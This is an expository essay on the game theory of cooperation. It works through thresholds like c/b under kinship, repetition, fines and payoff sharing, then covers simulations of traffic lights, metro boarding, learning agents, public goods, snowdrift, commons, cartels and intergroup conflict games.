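Even with the assumption, a player who cooperates with someone who always defects ends at −1, while a player who defects ends at 0. Over a long series, each player therefore does best by doing the same as the other. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because defection is no longer dominant, but if both players are defecting, neither has a reason to switch alone.

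### A simulation of agents that can join groups

The 2008 paper also includes a simulation of a simple ecosystem. Agents wander at random over a surface where food grows at random. An agent uses 2 units of energy per time step to move and gains 10 when it eats. It dies when its energy reaches 0 and splits in two when it reaches 100. Agents that meet can link up into groups, and belonging to a group divides the energy an agent uses by a number called the group advantage. Offspring inherit their parents' probabilities of joining and leaving groups, with small random changes. Gershenson ran the simulation 100 times for each value of the group advantage. Each run started with 100 agents and lasted 10,000 steps.

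He measured an agent's satisfaction by its energy, and the system's satisfaction by the share of agents in the largest group. As the group advantage increased, the system's satisfaction and the population rose, but the agents' average satisfaction fell and less food was left on the surface. This is probably because the same supply of food supports more agents when each meal lasts longer. With a group advantage of 4, for instance, one meal lasts an agent in a group 20 steps instead of 5. The agents multiply until food becomes scarce, and the average agent is then hungrier than before.

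Gershenson takes this as an illustration that satisfaction and survival are different, and he writes that the experiments "are not attempted as a proof". The rise in the system's satisfaction is weak evidence, because he defined satisfaction as the extent of grouping and then rewarded grouping. The growth in population is more informative because it was not part of that definition.

The simulation does not support the premise about friction either. Gershenson did not calculate friction for it. He uses the word more loosely there, for competition between neighbours over food, and considers that a high group advantage reduces it. But by his formula, a fall in the agents' average satisfaction is positive friction. Going from a low to a high group advantage would then increase both friction and the satisfaction of the system. (The comparison is a rough one, because the number of agents changes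 too.)

Agents in this simulation also have no temptation to defect. An agent keeps the energy it saves by joining a group, so it isn't making a sacrifice for the others. The simulation has a conflict between the number of agents and their average energy, but not the conflict of the prisoner's dilemma.

### Heylighen's account of social friction

Francis Heylighen, who supervised Gershenson's doctorate, uses the same ideas in a theory of social evolution. His *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* compares conflict between people to friction between objects. In both cases, one process unintentionally obstructs another and wastes resources. Agents that obstruct others tend to meet resistance, so he expects evolution to favour behaviour that causes less friction. For example, a rabbit that digs near an ants' nest will eventually dig somewhere else because the ants keep undoing its work.

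He argues that institutions do this job in human societies. He uses the word broadly to mean any agreed system of rules, together with the means to enforce it. For example, a priority rule at a narrow crossing lets everyone through with little delay.

Mediators can also develop without any agreement. An animal that crosses a field flattens the grass, which makes it easier for others to follow, and they flatten it further until there is a path. Biologists call this indirect cooperation through a shared environment stigmergy. Heylighen believes stigmergy avoids the prisoner's dilemma, partly because agents and their environment need different resources, so they don't compete and can easily come to benefit each other. Stigmergy also works without rational choice, which he thinks the dilemma assumes.

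The second reason is mistaken if payoffs are growth rates, because defectors then spread without anyone making a choice. The first reason works for the path because making it takes no extra effort from an animal that was going that way anyway. If a tree falls across the path, each animal is better off leaving the others to clear it, so the dilemma returns. Hardin's herdsmen also share an environment, and they ruin the grass even though they don't compete with it. Heylighen answers that an unsustainable relation between agents and environment cannot last, because one or the other will change and end it. This is true of the pasture, but the relation may end because the grass is gone.

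### Traffic lights and metro trains

The premise has worked better as a design rule. In Gershenson's traffic system, each light keeps a running count of the cars approaching or waiting at red, and turns green when the count reaches a threshold. When only a few cars are waiting, the count rises slowly, so others have time to join them and they set off as a group. Larger groups reach the threshold sooner and may not have to stop at all, and the gaps between groups leave room for cross traffic. The lights coordinate this way without communicating.

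The first version did well in light traffic but very badly in heavy traffic, because the lights changed too often. Adding a minimum time between changes solved this. In a more realistic simulation, a later version that also avoided splitting up groups of cars raised average speed by 30%, halved the number of stopped cars and cut average waiting times to a seventh, compared with lights that did not respond to traffic. In *Self-organizing Systems*, Gershenson reports a further test with two colleagues in an advanced traffic simulator, using real data from an avenue in Brussels. Waiting times were 50% lower than with the existing "green wave", which times the lights so that cars at a steady speed meet a series of green ones.

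These are large improvements, but the simulated drivers had no opportunity to defect. They drove as fast as they could and stopped when the light was red or another car was in the way. The city's satisfaction was based on the average speeds and waiting times of all vehicles, so whatever helped the average driver also raised the city's satisfaction.

Gershenson (2009), in *Self-organizing urban transportation systems*, restates the rule that minimising friction between the parts of a system maximises the system's satisfaction. In a footnote, he warns that this is not the same as maximising local satisfaction, which can lead to "selfishness" or "cheating", when an agent can do better by behaving in a way that harms the system. A defector does this, so a designer who rewards each part for its own payoff would reward defection.

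In theory, public transport passengers who arrive at random wait least if trains come at equal intervals. But a late train finds more passengers at the next station, which delays it further, while the train behind it has fewer to pick up and catches up. Gershenson and Pineda (2009), in *Why Does Public Transport Not Arrive on Time?*, simulated this and found that without any restrictions the intervals always became unequal. Adjusting the maximum stopping time to the number of passengers cut delays to about a sixth of what they were without any control, except when passengers were arriving very fast.

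Gershenson (2011), in *Self-Organization Leads to Supraoptimal Performance in Public Transportation Systems*, then let each train set its own departure time based on the time since the last train, the distance to the next one and the number of people waiting. In his simulations, passengers waited longer at stations than with equal intervals, but their total waiting time was shorter because trains stood idle less. A designer who only minimised waiting at each station would have missed this solution. The rule leaves some passengers worse off, since a train may leave while people are still waiting to board.

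The best real-world evidence is a trial in the Mexico City Metro. Carreón, Gershenson and Pineda (2017), in *Improving public transportation systems with self-organization*, describe how boarding passengers used to push and block those getting off. In December 2016 the researchers put signs on the platforms at Balderas station to show where the doors would be, where to wait and which area to keep clear. Getting on and off became about 10 to 15% faster, and passengers obstructed closing doors 15 to 25% less. Passengers formed queues on their own, although the researchers had expected them to gather in clusters. The metro then introduced the signs at other busy stations.

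The trial comes closer to a social dilemma than the traffic lights do, because these passengers had a choice. Gershenson later described pushing as a selfish approach that might seem to benefit the individual but makes the system inefficient. If pushing benefited a passenger whatever the others did, signs alone would not have removed the temptation. Perhaps most people were happy to queue as long as others did too, or perhaps an orderly queue made pushing in more embarrassing. Carreón and colleagues measured boarding times and blocked doors, but not what a passenger gains by pushing, so it is unclear whether the signs helped people overcome a prisoner's dilemma or coordinate on something they already preferred.

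## How much must incentives change before cooperation pays the individual?

Lowering the cost of helping, c, or raising the benefit increases what two cooperators earn, but defection stays dominant as long as c is above zero. Even if c falls from 1 to 0.1, either cooperator could still gain 0.1 by defecting. An individual does better by cooperating only if some of the benefit comes back to them or they would lose something by defecting.

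### Caring about the partner

Suppose a player values each unit of the partner's material payoff, such as money, at a units of their own. Cooperating lowers the player's own material payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, which the player values at ab. The player therefore cooperates if ab > c, or a > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a has to be above 1/3, so players can care much less about each other than about themselves and still cooperate.

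Caring about the other player's payoff promotes cooperation only when players choose their actions. If payoffs are growth rates, a generous type in a well-mixed population still earns c less than the defectors, so it dies out however much its members care.

### Meeting one's own type

Cooperators can spread if they receive more help than defectors do. Suppose an individual meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a fraction x cooperates. The average payoffs are then

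f_C = b(r + (1 − r)x) − c

f_D = b(1 − r)x

Cooperators' average payoff exceeds defectors' by rb − c, whatever share x of the population cooperates. Cooperators therefore spread if r is greater than c/b, a threshold that is again 1/3 in the running example. If r = 0.5, cooperators earn 0.65 and defectors 0.15 even when only a tenth of the population cooperates.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived the condition rb > c, now known as Hamilton's rule, for help between relatives. In his version r is relatedness, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines as the probability that a gene variant sampled from the helper is identical by descent to one at the same place in the recipient's genome. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, a gene for helping siblings would spread, but a gene for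 helping cousins would not, because b would have to be more than 8. *Evolution of Cooperation* mentions the extreme case of the sterile worker ant, which can pass on its genes only by helping relatives such as the queen.

### Playing again

The same partner can also return the help later. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w, so a pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. A player who defects now saves the cost of helping in this round and all later ones, which is c/(1 − w) on average, but loses the partner's help from the next round on, which is worth wb/(1 − w). Cooperating is therefore at least as good if w ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough, even though the pair then plays only 1.5 rounds on average.

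The argument fails if the players know which round is the last. Defecting in that round can't lose a player any future help, so both defect. They then have no future help to lose in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium in the repeated game, however likely another round is, because a player who starts by cooperating with a permanent defector loses 1 in the first round and gains nothing afterwards. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, point out that the repeated game becomes a coordination game once w is high enough, so each type does better if it is already common. In a well-mixed population, conditional cooperators earn more than permanent defectors if they make up more than 1/18 of the population when w = 0.9, or more than half when w = 0.5.

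*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* notes that endlessly repeated games have infinitely many equilibria besides these two, and that players may disagree about which they prefer. Permanent retaliation is also fragile, because a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good.

People can also react to what a partner has done to others. Suppose that cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and that they know a partner's reputation with probability q. Among such cooperators, a defector gets (1 − q)b and a cooperator gets b − c, so cooperation pays if q > c/b. Here too, a few cooperators among defectors do badly, because they sometimes help defectors they don't recognise. Ito and Tanimoto (2020) point out in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* that repetition and reputation weaken only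 the temptation to exploit a cooperator, while kinship also weakens the motive to defect for fear of being exploited.

### Fines

A fine deters defection if it exceeds c, the amount a defector gains. In the running example, any fine above 1 is enough, although defecting lowers the partner's payoff by 3. If inspectors catch only a fraction p of defections, the fine must exceed c/p, which is 4 in the example when they catch one in four.

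If the fine deters both players from defecting, nobody pays it, but the inspectors still need wages. Two cooperators get 4 more in total than two defectors. If enforcement costs 1.5 per game, the pair keeps 2.5 of this gain, and if it costs more than 4, they would be better off without enforcement. A cheaper mediator can therefore be better for the pair than a stricter one, as long as the expected fine stays above c.

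### Sharing payoffs

Suppose both players put a share s of their payoffs into a pool and split it equally. Each player then ends up with 1 − s/2 of their own payoff and s/2 of the partner's. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, so it pays if

(s/2)b > (1 − s/2)c, or s > 2c/(b + c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the players have to pool more than half of their payoffs. Each player gets back half of what they put in, so pooling half is the same as giving a quarter of one's payoff directly to the other player. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* finds the same one-quarter threshold for this game with 1 added to each payoff. It calls the largest share that players can keep without making defection the better choice the game's self-interest level, which here is 3/4.

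If each player hands over exactly a quarter, the donation game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

With a transfer of 0.5, each player gets the same from cooperating as from defecting, so a slightly larger transfer makes cooperation dominant. The transfer doesn't change the payoffs of two cooperators, since each pays 0.5 and receives 0.5.

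A transfer from only one player can be enough to make the other cooperate. If only Row promises to hand over a little more than a third of their payoff, Column does better by cooperating, because Column gives up 1 and gets back slightly more than a third of the 3 that Row receives. Row has no share in Column's payoff and still defects. Row ends up with almost 2 and Column with slightly more than 0. Both do better than under mutual defection, but together they get only 2 of the 4 they would get if both cooperated.

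With more than two players, the share of their payoffs that players can keep depends on who receives the rest. The same paper considers three players who each give up 1 to help. If each player's help is worth 3 and goes only to the next player in a circle, they can each keep 3/4 of their payoffs by giving a quarter to the player who helps them. If they instead split what they give away equally between the other two, they can keep only 3/5, because part of each transfer goes to someone whose choice doesn't affect the giver. If each player's help is also split equally between the other two, they can keep at most 3/5 under any arrangement.

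Players need a binding agreement, because someone who has received help would rather keep the whole payoff. They also need a currency that everyone values equally. The paper does not settle how to divide the gains fairly when the players' payoffs differ. According to the paper, cooperation may also harm outsiders, for example when companies collude. Two competitors that each own a quarter of the other's profits have less reason to undercut each other, which is bad for their customers.

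### When sharing weakens effort

The formula for s assumes that players share costs as well as benefits. Business partners can often split their revenue but not the time they spent earning it. If each player bears all of c and they pool only the benefits they receive, a cooperator gets back (s/2)b, so s must exceed 2c/b for cooperation to be worthwhile. In the running example, this raises the required share from a half to two thirds. If b is less than 2c, even complete pooling doesn't make cooperation worthwhile. With b = 1.5, for instance, a cooperator gets back at most 0.75 for a cost of 1.

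Pooling of this kind also discourages work that players do for their own benefit. With two thirds pooled, a player bears the full cost of the work but keeps only two thirds of what it yields. Work that costs 1 and yields 1.4 is worth doing for a player who keeps all of the yield, but with pooling the player would get only 0.93 and would stop. The pair would then lose the net gain of 0.4. A larger pooled share discourages more of this useful work, so the best share is just large enough to make cooperating better for the player than defecting.

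### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the gap between individual and group interests by adding α times the total payoff of all players to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α that makes an outcome with the highest total payoff a Nash equilibrium.

In the donation game, a player who defects on a cooperator gains c but lowers the total by b − c, and so loses α(b − c) of the bonus. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if this loss is at least as large as the gain, so the selfishness level is c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the level is 1/2, which is the defector's gain of 1 divided by the pair's loss of 2. If b were only 1.1, the level would be 10, because defecting would lower the pair's total by only 0.1.

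The bonus includes the player's own payoff, so at α = 1/2 the player's own payoff has a weight of 1.5 and the partner's has a weight of 0.5. The partner's payoff therefore counts a third as much as the player's own, which is the threshold for a. Dividing both weights by 2 gives 3/4 and 1/4, the shares a player keeps and hands over. Apt and Schäfer prove that several models of altruism can be converted into each other in this way.

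*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* objects that the selfishness level doesn't explain where the bonus comes from. The conversion largely answers this objection, because the scaled-down bonus can come out of the players' existing payoffs.

More importantly, Apt and Schäfer require only that the best outcome be an equilibrium, not that cooperation be dominant. This makes no difference in the donation game. But with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1, a bonus of α = 1/3 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, while no bonus stops mutual defection from being one too, because a lone cooperator lowers the total as well as their own payoff.

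The selfishness level is infinite for some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons in which each herdsman chooses how much of a pasture to use. His payoff is that amount times the fraction left unused. With two herdsmen, the total payoff is highest when they use half of the pasture between them, say a quarter each. If one then uses 0.26 instead of 0.25, his payoff rises by 0.0024 and the total falls by only 0.0001, so α would have to be at least 24 to deter him. If he uses 0.251, α would have to be at least 249. Because the total hardly changes near its peak, smaller excesses take larger bonuses to prevent, and only pooling the payoffs completely would remove the incentive for every excess.

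### Why c/b keeps returning

| What changes | Condition for cooperation | b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the partner's payoff | a > c/b | 1/3 |
| Extra chance of meeting one's own type | r > c/b | 1/3 |
| Chance of another round | w ≥ c/b | 1/3 |
| Chance of knowing a partner's reputation | q > c/b | 1/3 |
| Share of payoff handed to the partner | more than c/(b + c) | 1/4 |
| Share of payoff pooled | s > 2c/(b + c) | 1/2 |
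| Multiple of the total added to each payoff | α ≥ c/(b − c) | 1/2 |
| Fine | more than c | 1 |

A cooperator always gives up c, and in the first four rows gets back, or values, some fraction of b. That fraction must be larger than c/b for cooperation to benefit the individual. Sharing payoffs gives different numbers because it also passes on part of c. A fine gives back none of b, so b doesn't appear in its condition.

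Making cooperation more productive therefore affects the choice only if something comes back to the cooperator. In that case, raising b from 3 to 30 lowers the required weight, or chance of another round, from 1/3 to 1/30.

The shared threshold depends on what Taylor and Nowak call "equal gains from switching". In the donation game, a defector gains c whatever the partner does, so T − R equals P − S. Their general formulas give different thresholds when T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Repeated play sustains cooperation if w exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2. For two players who care about each other, mutual cooperation is stable only if the weight each puts on the other's payoff exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. If the weight is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player prefers to do the opposite of the other.

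With payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, the required weight would be 4/3. Even players who valued each other's payoffs as much as their own would defect on a cooperator, because defecting raises the pair's total from 6 to 7. Repeated play can still sustain mutual cooperation in this game if w is above 2/3, although the players would earn more by taking turns defecting.

The conditions also solve different problems. Fines and shared payoffs change the payoff from each choice, caring changes what a player wants, and assortment changes only who meets whom. Assortment lets cooperators spread in a population but gives a player no reason to help a partner whose choice is already fixed, since defecting still saves c. For example, a gene for helping siblings can spread under Hamilton's rule even if helping reduces the helper's own number of offspring.

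### Sharing rewards among learning agents

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated how much reward agents have to share in games too complex for a payoff table. The agents were programs that learned by trial and error over many steps. In one game, seven agents picked apples from patches. Apples grew back more slowly when fewer were left in a patch, and not at all once it was empty. The apples lasted in training runs with up to four agents, but with five or more, the agents stripped the patches and total reward collapsed.

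The researchers then made these selfish agents share more and more of their rewards. The group earned 295 on average when each agent kept 33%, and 540 when each kept 29%. Sharing more brought no further improvement. In another game, apples grew only if somebody cleaned a polluted river, and the agents could keep between 25 and 29% of their rewards. In one run, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and earned only its share of the others' harvest.

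With seven agents, everyone gets the same reward when each agent keeps a seventh, or 14%, of its own. The agents could keep about twice that. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more also helps agents learn, because an agent that gets the same reward as everyone else can't easily tell whether its own actions contributed, and may become "lazy". New agents with no history of selfish play did best at the estimated threshold, not with equal rewards. The estimates are rough because they rest on five runs per game and a few levels of sharing.

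In a third game, in which agents ate mushrooms that rewarded either themselves or the others, sharing slightly lowered the total. This game was not a social dilemma, because generous behaviour already benefited the individual in the long run. In the apple game, even with sharing, seven agents earned less in total than one agent alone, because they coordinated badly.

### A simulation of partial pooling

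In *Group-level selection avoids the tragedy of the commons* (2020), Hintze, Staudacher and colleagues tested partial pooling in an evolving population. The agents played a public goods game in groups of five. Each could contribute 1 unit to a pot, which the simulation multiplied and divided equally among the five. Each agent then kept a fraction i of its net payoff, and the group pooled the rest and split it equally.

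With a multiplier of m, a contribution changes the contributor's own payoff by m/5 − 1 and the group's average payoff by (m − 1)/5. If the player's own payoff has weight i and the group average has weight 1 − i, contributing benefits the player when m > 1 + 4i. The multiplier must therefore exceed 5 with no pooling (i = 1), 3 with half pooled (i = 0.5), and 1 with everything pooled (i = 0).

In the simulation, each agent inherited a probability of contributing, with occasional mutations, and agents with higher payoffs had more offspring. Hintze and colleagues tried multipliers from 3 to 6 and values of i from 0 to 1, running 100 populations for 100,000 generations for each combination. Cooperation evolved where the formula predicted.

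Agents could also fine defectors at a cost to themselves. The larger the fine and the less it cost to impose, the lower the multiplier at which cooperation evolved. Once everyone cooperated, there was nobody left to punish, so the inherited tendency to punish drifted at random. But with pooling, fines also reduced cooperators' payoffs, because a fined defector had less to put into the pool.

Hintze and colleagues conclude that cooperation is universal once agents keep less than half of their payoffs, and that high taxes and a basic income tied to economic output could have this effect in society. The one-half figure depends on the multipliers they chose. The lowest was 3, which is exactly the threshold for cooperation when agents pool half of their payoffs. With a multiplier of 2, agents would have to pool more than three quarters, and with 1.5, more than seven eighths.

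The analogy with a basic income is also weaker than it looks. Everyone in this game already receives the same amount from the pot, so pooling those payments alone would change nothing. Pooling promotes cooperation here only because the group bears part of each contributor's cost. The agents also had no private work to neglect and no way to leave the pool, so the simulation could not show whether pooling reduces effort or drives away the most productive members.

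## What changes with more than two players, or with groups inside groups?

With more than two players, defecting is not always best for the individual, and full cooperation is not always best for the group. If the players are divided into smaller groups, helping one's own group can harm everyone else.

### The linear public goods game

In the linear public goods game, each of N players can keep one unit or put it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all N players. Hintze and colleagues simulated this game with groups of five.

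A contributor gives up 1 and gets back r/N, so their own payoff changes by r/N − 1. The group's total payoff changes by r − 1. Contributing is therefore bad for the individual but good for the group if r is between 1 and N. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains that there is no dilemma outside this range, because contributing does not benefit the group if r is below 1, and it benefits the contributor too if r is above N. Economists call r/N the marginal per capita return, which is the amount each player gets from one more unit in the pot.

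With N = 4 and r = 1.6, each unit contributed to the pot returns 0.4 to every player. The contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain a total of 1.2, so the group gains 0.6. If all four contribute, each ends up with 1.6, compared with 1 if nobody does. If one player keeps their unit instead, that player ends up with 2.2 and the others with 1.2. The defector gains 0.6 by switching but finishes 1 unit ahead of the others, because all four get the same share of the pot and the defector also keeps their own unit.

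With two players, this is a donation game in which a contribution costs the giver c = 1 − r/2 and gives the partner b = r/2. If r = 1.5, then c = 0.25 and b = 0.75, which is the running example with every payoff divided by four. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) note in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* that a larger game is equivalent to a set of donation games in which each member plays every other. With N = 4 and r = 1.6, a contributor gives 0.4 to each of three partners at a cost of 0.2 per partner. The ratio c/b is 1/2, so a player who values the others' payoffs more than half as much as their own will contribute.

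### The effect of group size

Whether a larger group makes the dilemma worse depends on what stays the same as the group grows.

| Players | r = 1.6: contributor's loss | r = 1.6: group's gain | r/N = 0.4: contributor's loss | r/N = 0.4: group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 15 |

If r stays fixed as the group grows, more people divide the same return, as when a village shares a catch of fish. Each contributor gets back less, so the loss from contributing approaches the whole unit. If r/N stays fixed, newcomers benefit without reducing anyone else's share, as with a street light. The contributor's loss then stays the same while the group's gain grows.

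If players care about each other's payoffs, it matters a lot whether r or r/N stays fixed as the group grows. With r fixed at 1.6, the minimum weight a player must put on the others' payoffs to contribute rises from 1/4 in a pair to about 0.62 in a group of 40. With r/N fixed at 0.4, it falls from 1/2 in a group of four to 1/26 in a group of 40.

The experiments in *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) fit this pattern. People contributed more in groups of 40 than in groups of four when the marginal per capita return was 0.5 in both. In a game where the benefit of full cooperation did not grow with the group, larger groups cooperated less. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) finds that groups of intermediate size cooperate most when the benefit of the good grows at first and then levels off.

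### Rising and falling returns

Real public goods are rarely linear. The first few people clearing a road usually achieve more than the last few, while contributions to a bridge achieve nothing until there are enough to finish it. If one more player in a group of N contributes 1 unit and this raises the total return by Δ, the contributor gets back Δ/N and the group as a whole gets Δ. The contribution benefits the contributor if Δ is greater than N, and the group if Δ is greater than 1.

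Hauert and McAvoy study goods for which the multiplier r changes steadily with the number of contributors. In the two four-player examples below, r either falls from 5 with one contributor to 2 with four, or rises from 2 to 5. The group's net gain is the total return minus the units contributed.

| Contributors | Falling r: total return | Added by the last contributor | Group's net gain | Rising r: total return | Added by the last contributor | Group's net gain |
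|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | −1 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 16 |

If r falls as more players contribute, the first contribution adds 5, which is more than the number of players, so a player gains by contributing when nobody else does. The second adds 3, which benefits the group but not the contributor. If players pursue their own payoffs, only one therefore contributes, while the group does best with two or three contributors. With four, the group's net gain is no higher than with one.

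If r rises with the number of contributors, a lone contributor loses by contributing, but a player gains by joining two or three others. So either everyone contributes or nobody does. Contributors still always earn 1 less than defectors in the same group. A player who stops contributing when the other three contribute therefore earns more than they do, but less than before. Hauert and McAvoy call this spite, because the player accepts a loss in order to harm the others more.

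### Snowdrifts and volunteers

The snowdrift game is a two-player game with falling returns. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and either can clear it. A clear road is worth b to each, and clearing it costs c, which they split if both shovel. With b = 3 and c = 1, each gets 2.5 if both shovel. If only one shovels, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 3. If neither shovels, both get 0.

Each driver would rather stay in the car if the other shovels, but would rather shovel than have nobody do it. The pair's total is 5 whether one or both shovel, so a driver who leaves the work to the other lowers the other's payoff by 0.5 without changing the total. If shovelling cost 4, more than a clear road is worth to one driver but less than it is worth to both together, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

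In a well-mixed population playing the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators do better than defectors when they are rare and worse when they are common. The population settles at 80% cooperators and an average payoff of 2.4, slightly below the 2.5 everyone would get if all cooperated.

The volunteer's dilemma extends this to larger groups. One volunteer is enough to provide b to everyone, but each volunteer pays the full c. The best outcome for the group has exactly one volunteer, and the players may have no way to agree on who it should be. If they all volunteer with the same probability, this is an equilibrium when the chance that none of the others volunteers is c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the results are:

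| Players | Chance that a given player volunteers | Chance that nobody does | Average payoff | Average payoff with one chosen volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 11% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 31% | 23% | 2 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 11% | 30% | 2 | 2.9 |

Larger groups fail more often, although they have more potential volunteers. In *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024) report that the average payoff also falls as the group grows if the task needs a fixed number of volunteers greater than one. They contrast this with tasks that succeed as long as no more than a fixed number of people shirk. For example, a hacker may attack a company only if enough employees have ignored the security instructions. If cooperating requires a small enough sacrifice, the group in this second game can settle into a stable mix of cooperators and shirkers,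 and the share of cooperators in that mix rises with group size. But the average payoff still falls, and in a very large group almost any starting point leads to everyone shirking.

These results assume that the cost of volunteering is the same for everyone. In *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) let the cost vary between players, who each know only their own. Average welfare then always rises with group size, even where the chance of success falls. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost of volunteering.

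### Threshold goods

A threshold good provides no benefit until enough people contribute, and contributions beyond that point add nothing. In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2025), six players each received one coin per round to keep or invest. If at least four invested, all six received 2 coins.

If exactly three others invest, a player who also invests gains 1 and raises the group's total by 11. In every other case, investing lowers both the player's payoff and the group's total by 1. So once the others have chosen, the choice that is better for the player is also better for the group. The players still disagree about who should invest, because when four invest, each investor ends up with 2 coins and each of the other players with 3. There are two kinds of equilibrium, one with exactly four investors and one with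 none. The group gets 14 coins with four investors, 12 if all six invest and 6 if nobody does.

### The tragedy of the commons

People can use a street light without using it up, but a cow that eats grass leaves less for the others. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the shared pasture, each herdsman's payoff is the amount he uses times the fraction left unused. Their total payoff peaks at 0.25, when the herdsmen together use half the pasture.

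A herdsman does best to use half of the pasture the others leave. If all N herdsmen do this, each uses 1/(N + 1) of the pasture. Two herdsmen then use two thirds of it for a total payoff of 0.22, four use 80% for 0.16, and ten use 91% for 0.08. More grazing makes all grazing less productive, and a herdsman who does a tenth of the grazing bears only a tenth of that damage.

Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each herdsman's best amount of grazing depends on how much the others graze. The more they graze, the less he gains by grazing more, as in the snowdrift game. This limits how much each one grazes, but it does not save the pasture when there are many herdsmen.

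The review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* notes that field research usually treats a commons as a whole and pays little attention to its individual users. Elinor Ostrom's well-known principles for managing commons, which she derived from such research, have the same focus. Laboratory experiments do study individuals' choices, but in much simpler settings.

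### Cartels

A cartel is a group of companies that cooperate at their customers' expense. Suppose two firms can make a product for 1 per unit, and four customers value it at 5, 4, 3 and 2. Each firm charges either 3 or 2. Each customer buys one unit from the cheaper firm if the price is no higher than the product's value to them, and the firms split the sales if their prices are the same.

| | Firms' profits | Customers' gain | Total |
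|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 3 | 3, 3 | 3 | 9 |
| One charges 3, the other 2 | 0, 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Both charge 2 | 2, 2 | 6 | 10 |

For the firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, in which charging 3 is the cooperative choice. If both charge 3, together they gain 2 and their customers lose 3. The total falls by 1 because the customer who values the product at 2 no longer buys it. Governments that ban price-fixing are therefore trying to stop firms from cooperating in this dilemma.

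In the 1990s, the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, fixed its price around the world. According to the US Department of Justice, they adopted the slogan "Our competitors are our friend. Our customers are the enemy!" Connor (1998) estimates that the lysine and citric acid cartels overcharged American buyers by at least $250 million in 1994 and 1995. He adds that price-fixers now face costs of five times the harm to buyers. A cartel gains no more than its customers lose, so by the earlier rule for fines, costs that high should deter any cartel with more than a one-in-five chance of getting caught.

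Some people are reluctant to benefit at an outsider's expense. In a laboratory game, players cooperated less with each other when doing so harmed a third person, apparently because they felt guilty.

### Conflict between teams

Customers in the cartel example can't retaliate. In *The Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma Game as a Model of Intergroup Conflict*, the psychologist Gary Bornstein proposed a game between two teams for conflicts in which both sides can act. All members of a team are better off if they all join the fight against the other team, but each member is better off staying out.

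In a common version, each team has three players, and a token is worth 2 to a player who keeps it. A player who contributes a token gives 1 to each member of their own team, including themselves, and takes 1 from each member of the other team. The contributor loses 1, the contributor's team gains 1, and the six players together lose 2. If each player has one token and each team acts as one, every player's payoff is:

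| | Team B keeps its tokens | Team B contributes |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A keeps its tokens** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Team A contributes** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of the running example, with keeping a token as the cooperative choice. Keeping a token is therefore defection within the team but cooperation between the teams. Similarly, a soldier who deserts lets down his own army, but if the soldiers on both sides deserted, the war would end. By Gershenson's 2008 formula, contributing a token reduces friction if we average over the team (−1/3) but increases it if we average over all six players (+1/3).

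Weisel and Zultan report that in a 1994 experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef, players contributed about twice as often when their team faced an opposing team as they did in a dilemma with the same payoffs within the team but no opposing team. They did so even though contributing against an opposing team made the two teams together worse off.

Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv tested in 2008 whether people contribute to help their own team or to hurt the other. They gave each player ten tokens and added a second, harmless pool, which paid each teammate 1 per token and took nothing from the other team. A token in either pool cost the contributor a net 1 and earned the team a net 1. A token in the harmless pool also raised the total for all six players by 1, while one in the harmful pool lowered it by 2. A player who only wanted to help the team so had no reason to use the harmful pool.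 Nearly all contributions went to the harmless one. When teammates could talk beforehand, they contributed more to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one.

Most contributors in Bornstein's original game probably also wanted to help their team, and harmed the other team only because the rules gave them no other way to help. Hostility seems to matter more when people can express it by withholding help from a rival group, especially if the groups strongly dislike each other.

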